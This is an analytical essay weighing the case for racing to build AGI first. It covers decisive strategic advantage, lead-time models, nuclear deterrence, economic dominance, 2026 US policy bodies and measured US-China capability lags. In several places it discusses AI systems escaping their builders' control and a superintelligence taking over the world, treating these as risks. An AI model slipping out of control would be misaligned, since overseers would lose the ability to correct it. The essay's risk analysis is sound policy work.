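# The case for and against racing to build AGI first

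## The proposal to be first, and where it comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Some researchers, company heads and officials, many of them American, argue that a country or firm they trust should build it before anyone else. They reason that whoever is first can protect itself and keep terrorists and hostile governments from turning the technology against others. Critics answer that trying to be first creates its own dangers, including war and AI systems that nobody can control.

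### Terms

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in how capable a system must be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires a system to match the most competent humans, which puts AGI further off than a less demanding definition would. Much of the case for being first is about superintelligence (ASI), an AI system far more capable than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. AGI matters to that case because a system that can do most cognitive work can also do AI research, and AI systems that improve AI systems might set off an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress. The step from AGI to superintelligence could then be short.

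American official language now makes this less clear. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most documents, as STL.News reported in *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The order renames the whole field, including ordinary chatbots, and officials still have to propose a definition, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. An American official who claims that the country leads the world in super intelligence therefore means that it leads in AI, while researchers still use the term in its older sense.

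Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it, and needs only the chips to run it. The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current capability. If the nearest rival will match today's best system in seven months, the lead is seven months. How much the leader can do with that time depends on how fast AI is progressing. Seven months might be enough for only a somewhat better product at the ordinary pace, but for much more in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

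### Who should be first

Supporters of the proposal disagree about who should be first. Some want a government project, in which the state pools researchers, chips and money and guards the work as it would a weapons programme. Others favour a leading company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has long defended its own work by arguing that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to people who care less. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sketched a third option in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead together. The allies would secure their chip supply, scale up fast, keep key hardware from adversaries and offer a share of the benefits to countries that join them.

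The forms overlap, since a government project would almost certainly hire the companies, but they differ in who would control the finished system. A president and the security services would control one built by a government project, while a board and a chief executive would control one built by a company. Members of a coalition would have to agree before acting, which is slower and perhaps safer.

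### The seven claims

Few supporters write the argument out in full. Reconstructed, it runs like this:

1. Being first gives decisive power. The leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough to dominate all rivals, militarily or otherwise.
2. The lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it.
3. Nobody steals the system.
4. The leader can use its lead to stop others from misusing AI, including people who have built or downloaded systems of their own.
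5. The builder controls its system, and can correct it when it goes wrong.
6. Rivals do not strike first, by force or by sabotage, while the leader is still building.
7. Whoever ends up holding the power uses it well.

The proposal needs all seven. A leader that gets everything right except the third claim has built AGI for its rival as well, and one that gets everything right except the last has handed the world to a bad ruler. Suppose that each claim is 90% likely to hold, which is generous for some of them, and that they are independent:

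0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.48

So seven claims that each look safe give a bit less than even odds together. At 80% each, the figure falls to 21%.

The claims are not independent, though, and this can greatly raise or lower the chance that all seven hold. If they would all fail in the same circumstances, that chance is 90%. If no two would fail in the same circumstances, the seven 10% chances of failure add up to 70%, which leaves a 30% chance that they all hold. Some of the claims support one another. Good security protects the lead, and a longer lead gives the builder time to test its system before relying on it. Others conflict. The more convincing the promise of decisive power, the more reason a rival has to attack before the leader obtains it. A leader strong enough to stop misuse everywhere could also do a lot of harm if the wrong person is in charge.

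A defender can reply that no policy guarantees success, so the proposal only has to beat the alternatives. This is a better reply than disputing the percentages. A 48% chance of success is attractive if holding back offers 30%. Some of the risks may also be the same either way. If a rival would build AGI anyway, and just as carelessly, loss of control threatens everyone whether or not the trusted builder enters the race, so it gives no reason to stay out.

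That reply depends on two further assumptions. The first, that all failures are about equally bad, is false. A leader whose advantage disappears has wasted money and ended up level with its rival, but a leader that provokes a war or loses control of a superintelligent system may not get a second attempt. The second is that the rival would race regardless, which Rendall and colleagues dispute. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American push to get there first could start the contest its supporters say they are only responding to. They also expect a race to weaken safety practices and regulation, which would make claim 5 less likely to hold for the winner. If they are right, the alternative to racing is better than the defender assumes. Much of the disagreement is about what the rival would do.

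### From Bostrom to the Commission

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the central idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and argued that the answer depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that takes days or weeks, a second project is unlikely to be going through the same transition at the same time, and the first may end up with no competitor. If it takes many years, several projects may reach superintelligence at about the same time. Bostrom worried that rivalry would tempt teams to skimp on safety, and he favoured collaboration over racing. Later writers adopted his account of what the winner might gain but often omitted his warning.

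The best-known of them is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. His *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), published that June, estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together increased effective compute roughly tenfold a year. He extended these trends, added the gains from turning chatbots into agents that can use tools, and called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that hundreds of millions of AGIs could then automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year, and that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage.

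Aschenbrenner therefore expected the national security state to step in and the United States to have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. "No startup can handle superintelligence," he wrote. By his own account, at least two of the seven claims did not yet hold. He thought the leading laboratories treated security as an afterthought and were close to handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party. Reliable control of systems much smarter than humans was also an unsolved problem, though he thought it could be solved.

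Five months later, in November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put the proposal in its annual report. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report on the security side of the economic relationship with China. Rendall and colleagues quote it as recommending "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, but the commission's requests to Congress were less like that programme than the name suggests. It wanted authority for multiyear contracts and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, together with top defence priority for the supplies they need. Its recommendations do not bind Congress or the White House.

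People still compare AGI with the bomb, though not everyone thinks the comparison helps. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Two differences are clear from the seven claims. Unlike the physicists at Los Alamos, AI developers have to wonder whether what they build will follow their instructions, and they have private competitors selling almost equally good systems to the public.

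### Where American policy stands

The Trump administration describes AI development as a race but leaves the racing to companies. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan relies on lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supply, and exports of American technology to allies, and it contains no government project to build AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and Trump's statement from September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

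The government began to organise itself around that aim in the autumn of 2026. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a corporate lawyer and former financial regulator who had taken over the intelligence post two months earlier. The other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but other reports do not.

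The Force coordinates federal work "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", in the words of Trump's announcement. It answers to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its first task is to report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the federal government should play. According to STL.News, its members will also look at how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better.

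Clayton gave the reasoning in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*: "The risk of not being first is high." This is a weaker claim than the first one in the chain. A country can fear coming second without believing that being first would let it dominate the others. If that is its only fear, it might settle for staying level with its rivals. The remark also leaves open what a country would have to give up to be first.

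The Justice Department then announced its own task force on 5 November. The law firm Bracewell, in *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), describes the task force's purpose as protecting the American lead against compromise and acting against misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Those aims resemble claims 3 and 4, but the task force pursues them through investigations and prosecutions. These can deter thieves and fraudsters within reach of American courts, but they fall far short of stopping misuse around the world.

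The disagreement between Washington and Beijing was visible at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," Trump told the other leaders, according to Yonhap's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed careful management. Xi Jinping (2026), in the official *Full text* of his remarks, called for an "open, fair, just and nondiscriminatory environment" for cooperation in science and technology.

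Each man's position suits his country's situation. The country in front has the least to gain from shared rules, and a country that cannot freely buy the best American chips has good reason to ask for nondiscrimination. Earlier that week the US government had tightened its limits on remote access to such chips, as Castillo and Kurtenbach reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026).

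Both leaders nevertheless called for cooperation, according to an account from China's foreign ministry that EconoTimes relays in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In that account, Xi asked for joint work to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It includes no specific safety mechanism, though the two governments had agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI.

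The public record shows no single American project to build AGI. The Super Intelligence Force will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Officials do compare the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to apply AI to science, and building AGI is not part of it. Trump launched the mission in November 2025. The Chinese outlet Huxiu describes it in *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026) as an effort to combine AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories for scientific discovery. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects for it from more than 5,000 applications, in fields such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing.

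Competing firms still control frontier AI development. On 3 December 2026, members of the administration's task force met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. These measures supervise the companies separately and do not merge their work.

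Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true, since the years he named have yet to begin, and he was right that the security services would become involved. The Force's report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement. Trump has asked the Force to recommend what role the government should play, so it could still propose a government project.

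## How being first is supposed to give decisive power

Supporters of racing to build AGI first generally expect it to bring decisive power in stages, and few expect it to overpower a rival state on the day it is switched on. They expect AI systems to take over the research that improves AI, which would speed up progress and widen a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability. The leader would then use that advantage to gain weapons or wealth that no rival could match.

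A decisive strategic advantage, by Bostrom's definition, must be large enough for its holder "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). The United States has had the world's strongest armed forces for decades but has not met this standard, because Russia and China could destroy American cities if it tried to dictate to them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, examines how AI could affect deterrence, the resources behind national power and a state's ability to understand its situation. An edge from AGI in any of these areas would be valuable, but it would not by itself let a country rule all the others.

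### How a lead becomes a gap

AI research consists largely of having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. Skilled researchers are scarce and take decades to train. A developer whose AI can do researchers' work can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. The copies find better ways to train models, the next model is better at research, and the cycle repeats.

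But the cycle may not keep going. Good ideas get harder to find, and adding researchers does not add the chips they need for experiments. The cycle sustains itself only if each improvement makes the AI researchers better by enough for the next one to come at least as quickly. Otherwise progress slows down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat this as an open question, noting that returns to extra chips and data may diminish but that AI systems might find more efficient algorithms fast enough to make up for it.

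A simple model shows what such a speed-up would do to a lead. (The model and its arithmetic are the author's own illustration.) The leader is L months ahead, and both sides progress at the ordinary rate. Then the leader's AI crosses a threshold and multiplies its rate of progress by m. The follower crosses the same threshold L months later and speeds up by the same factor. In the meantime the leader has made m × L months' worth of ordinary progress. From then on both move at the same speed, so the gap stays at that size:

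gap before the threshold = L

gap after both have crossed it = m × L

| Lead in calendar months (L) | Gap if progress doubles (m = 2) | Gap if progress is ten times faster (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 months of ordinary progress | 60 months |
| 12 | 24 months | 120 months |
| 24 | 48 months | 240 months |

A six-month lead becomes a gap of one year or five years, depending on m, but the follower still reaches every level six calendar months after the leader does.

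Whether the capability gap or the calendar lag matters depends on what the leader wants to do. In a hacking contest, the side with the better AI at the time has the advantage, so the gap matters. For anything that has to be built, the lag matters too. Suppose a missile shield takes three years to build once an AI has designed it. If the follower's AI designs one six months later and its industry is as good, the follower finishes six months after the leader. The leader would have to use its advantage during those six months, while it has a shield and its rival does not.

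The model assumes that the follower speeds up as much as the leader, but a follower with fewer chips might not. If the leader progresses at ten times the ordinary rate and the follower at five, the gap widens by five months of ordinary progress every month. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) concludes that a "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage", because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms. It argues that tighter limits on China's access to chips and American models could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese companies the limits would hold back, but the point about experiments is sound.

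Copying shrinks the leader's advantage, because a follower that steals or imitates the leader's methods crosses the threshold sooner. If it crosses after two months instead of six, a tenfold speed-up produces a gap of 20 months rather than 60.

Supporters tend to assume that m will be about ten. Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress in one year implies this figure. So does a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. Rendall and colleagues also cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks.

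These are all forecasts, and the evidence from 2026 supports a much lower figure for now. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety and capability report released with the model in September, reports no sustained twofold acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues, writing the same month, find that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet self-sustaining. If m is still below two, a six-month lead is worth less than a year of ordinary progress. More capable systems could still cross a threshold, but nobody has yet observed the acceleration that the rest of the argument depends on.

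### Superiority on the battlefield

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq's army was the fourth-largest in the world and had dug in, but the coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, which gave the coalition guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights with a longer range at night.

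His numbers are consistent if m is ten and military technology advances as fast as AI does. A two-year lead then becomes 20 years, and a three-year lead becomes 30. If the pace of progress only doubles, a three-year lead becomes six years, which is much less than the coalition's lead.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because one side could have AI far better than any human while its rival's AI is still roughly human-level. Here he relies less on new tanks and aircraft than on things the side ahead could do quickly, such as shutting down a rival's forces by hacking, threatening the rival's leaders with small swarms of drones, and using engineered diseases. He adds that robot factories could later multiply the advantage by producing billions of drones.

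The Gulf War supports less of this than it seems to. The coalition won with equipment that its members had spent years manufacturing and learning to use. Blueprints alone would not have helped. Even after such a defeat, Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The war shows how badly an army with old equipment can lose, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war is poor evidence that one nuclear power could dominate another.

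Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposes an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would also seek military superiority. Superiority would be the stick, and the carrot would be a share of AI's benefits, offered to more and more countries. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition grew, its adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hopes that even a temporary advantage could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand permanently.

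In 1991 the United States had no equal, but Moscow still had thousands of nuclear warheads that Washington could not have forced it to give up. An eternal 1991 would therefore fall well short of world domination in Bostrom's sense. The entente is easier to believe in than Aschenbrenner's version because it requires less of the technology, but an adversary with nuclear weapons could refuse the bargain and survive. Amodei admits that the strategy would need "extraordinarily wise decisions" about how to balance threats and offers. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark calls it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

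### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might become dominant without threatening anybody. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought explores this slower route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative.

Economies have doubled in size roughly every 30 years in recent history. Large ones have not grown systematically faster than small ones, so their relative sizes have stayed about the same. AGI and capable robots could change this. A country could use its output to make more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. The larger economy would then grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

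Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. Take two economies of 60 and 40 that neither trade nor copy each other. By the time the smaller has doubled to 80, the larger has quadrupled to 240, and its share of the total has gone from 60% to 75%. The formula ends in infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth down. Davidson also notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

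Countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it went alone, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through AI. Britain's share rose eightfold in the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take America to about 70%. (A quarter cannot rise eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives an American share of about 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

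No country makes everything it needs, and chips in particular depend on suppliers in many places. Davidson does not think this dependence would stop a determined leader. Cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third for a while, but that would leave the relative sizes of their economies unchanged, and a very fast-growing economy would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

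Davidson considers copying a more serious threat to the leader's advantage. Adopting a technology has always been easier than inventing it, which is how Japan and later China grew so fast. A buyer can take a robot apart, and a competitor can train its model on the outputs of a better one. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell their services abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are there. Davidson imagines German workers following instructions from American AI to build advanced robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. Preventing this would take a large government effort and make Americans poorer in the short run. He thinks a bloc of democracies would most likely make the effort, by extending the existing limits on chip exports to China.

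One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* disagrees about leaks, arguing that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will have secrets to sell and no human spy will be able to join the team. That might protect algorithms, but it does little to protect products such as robots, which rivals can study once they are shipped.

Davidson adds that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by taking resources nobody owns yet, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company with $1 trillion of machinery that doubled every month would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere. He thought such fast doubling unlikely soon after AGI, though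 he later raised his estimate for the period after an intelligence explosion in software. He sets aside the possibility that a rival would use force to stop any of this.

### Bottlenecks and close rivals

The economic and military routes both depend on physical work, such as mining metal, building factories, testing weapons and training crews. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw a similar lesson from Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that quick military dominance is unlikely. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the right weapons, and robotics improves more slowly than software, advances in AI will take time to strengthen armies.

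Supporters have two replies. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would solve robotics and so remove this bottleneck along with the others. This may be right eventually, but existing factories would still have to build the first robot factories, and the follower would be building too. Anthropic's reply is stronger for the near term. It argues that a state could field a new AI capability within weeks, whether for finding software flaws, targeting weapons or coordinating drone swarms. That is plausible for software that runs on existing equipment. Hacking is therefore the most likely source of a sudden advantage, though hacking alone probably could not subdue a large country for long.

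Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a more basic doubt about how far ahead the leader must be. Supporters of racing seem to assume that a country whose AI reaches a certain level of capability could dominate every country below that level, even one just short of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more plausible that domination requires a wide gap. A country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one with today's systems, but not one whose AI is only slightly worse. Rivals could also keep the gap small by stealing models or sabotaging data centres.

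An intelligence explosion is the obvious way for a narrow gap to become a wide one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use. In the example above, a high m widens the lead but leaves less time to check each new system before the next one arrives.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing serves a country's own interest. They accept many of the racers' assumptions but argue that a race would raise the risk of catastrophe, that its winner might not dominate anyone, and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, is a better option. They sum this up in a table of payoffs. In the racers' version, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival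 does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because decisive power is uncertain. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

They warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order, but doubt about decisive power changes that order. If the prize were worth 3.5 instead of 3, racing would again be the better choice in every case. Their argument works only if the prize shrinks enough that it no longer beats mutual restraint. The claim that it shrinks this much rests on a judgement about probabilities that a supporter of racing who is confident of decisive power has no reason to accept.

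### Could superintelligence defeat nuclear weapons?

Even a very large conventional advantage is hard to use against a country that can answer with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this but argues that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrence. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers that countries now rely on to survive an attack. Tiny drones could slip across a border and sabotage warheads. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He also allows for methods not yet invented, such as a way to disable the weapons from a distance.

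The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), which Perry World House produced with RAND. In Rendall and colleagues' summary, he argues that countries could thwart these methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A country can protect its submarines by making them quieter, sending out decoys or jamming the sensors. It can counter a missile shield by building more missiles, hiding warheads among dummies or delivering them by another route.

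Defending a deterrent is also easier than destroying it, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive, while the attacker has to stop nearly all of them. One of Aschenbrenner's own examples, an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, shows how hard that is. Israel and its partners intercepted 99% of them, an excellent result against conventional warheads. If the warheads had been nuclear, the remaining three would have exploded, possibly in three cities. The leader would also be risking its own cities on a disarming strike it could not rehearse at full scale.

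Aschenbrenner could answer that countermeasures also take time to build, and that a rival cannot prepare against a method it has never imagined. The strength of this answer depends on how far behind the rival is. A rival whose AI is the equivalent of one year behind could probably use it to design decent countermeasures, but one whose AI is 20 years behind might not even understand what it was defending against. Fearon's case is therefore strong for the speed-ups that anyone has measured, and weaker for a full intelligence explosion, for which neither side has any evidence.

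LawAI, a research institute that works on AI and law, argues that the case for racing fails whether or not AGI undermines nuclear deterrence. If deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it doesn't, AGI is a grave threat to international security no matter who wins. Supporters of a race can still reply that it would be worse for an adversary to have this power, but this reply restates Clayton's fear of coming second.

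### What the atomic monopoly bought

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union, with help from its spies, tested its own in August 1949. The US monopoly on this revolutionary weapon lasted 49 months, more than twice the longest lead that Anthropic hopes to secure in AI.

The bomb helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much it contributed compared with the Soviet declaration of war. It let the United States bring most of its soldiers home while still promising to protect Western Europe. It may also have made Stalin more cautious. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, President Truman supplied the city by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin did not shoot down the transport planes and lifted the blockade the following May.

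The American nuclear monopoly did not let the United States dictate terms. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe during these years, and communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, offering to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused and continued its own programme, and the United States did not stop it.

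One reason was that the United States produced bombs slowly. It had about nine in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the country surrender. Soviet troops could still have overrun much of Western Europe. The United States did not have hundreds of bombs until after its monopoly had ended.

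The other reason was political. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, but Truman would not start such a war, and having more bombs would not have changed that. A government that won an AGI race might hold back in the same way, which would be good for the world but would leave its decisive advantage unused.

Unlike an atomic bomb, superintelligence might be able to design better bombs and build factories, which could remove the production problem that held the United States back. But domination would be harder in another respect, because China and Russia already have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate, while the Soviet Union had none during the American monopoly.

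## How large the lead is and how fast rivals catch up

The second claim in the case for racing is that the lead lasts long enough for the leader to use it. Nearly every careful measurement since 2025 has found the best Chinese models, or the best models that anyone can download, to be three to ten months behind the best American ones. The American lead has lasted so far, in the sense that rivals keep reaching the same level later. Half a year may be enough time to exploit a better hacking system, but it is very little time to build anything large.

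### Why the figures disagree

News reports often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7% in March, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October.

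The Stanford figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model had 1,464, a gap of 2.7%. That percentage depends on where the rating scale starts, which is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing anyone's vote. A win rate is easier to interpret. On the usual scale for these ratings, a model with a 39-point lead wins about 56% of the votes.

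Researchers can measure the lead in months by taking the follower's score and looking up when a leading model first reached it. The research institute Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so people often use them as a stand-in for China.

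A single model's score can give a misleading picture of the lead. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, but the uncertainty range was 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap Epoch AI was trying to measure.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. CAISI's method treats models as students sitting an exam. The chance that model i solves task j is

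p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimated the abilities from 16 benchmarks in five fields and gave each field equal weight.

DeepSeek's model scored close to the American leader, GPT-5.5, on well-known public tests. It scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one mathematics exam, and 90% to 96% on a set of hard science questions. The gap was wider on a programming test that CAISI had never published, where DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can choose which test results they report, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. CAISI is part of the US government, which often claims to be winning the race, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its figure is more credible than DeepSeek's.

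Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a shorter lag when it looked only at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about any other capability and called the network attack weaker evidence because there were fewer tests of that kind.

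Later estimates of the lag in hacking ability are no shorter than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists one from October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, five fields | 8 months |
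| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

All of these figures give the age of the American model that the follower has just matched, while a leader wants to know how long its newest model will stay ahead. The two can differ a lot after a sudden jump. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched an American model released only 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. But the best American model by then scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51, and nobody could know how long China would need to close that gap. AISI similarly says that its figure of 4 to 7 months does not predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models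 that improved greatly on hacking in April.

Reactions to a single release can give a misleading picture of the lead. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The article based this claim on Arena's votes, in which Kimi K3 beat the best American models at designing web pages and similar coding. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking skills. In a simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs inside the Chrome browser, the American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

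China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. But Chinese models are cheap and easy to adapt, and they often top the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the coding work that made Anthropic rich, which DeepSeek's celebrated R1 never could. Whether the leader gains decisive power depends less on revenue and usage than on how good the best system is and how many copies of it the leader can run.

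The top American company leads its domestic rivals by less than the United States leads China. In Epoch AI's May data, OpenAI's best model scored 159, and the best models from Google, Anthropic and Meta scored between 155 and 157. If 8 points are worth four months, OpenAI was one or two months ahead.

### How followers catch up

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists "drafting" close behind a leader, where they face less wind. Followers read papers and blog posts, hire people who have worked elsewhere, and can buy the same specialised training data that American companies use after the price has dropped. Just knowing that a method works saves them many failed experiments. Spies might also steal secrets or model weights.

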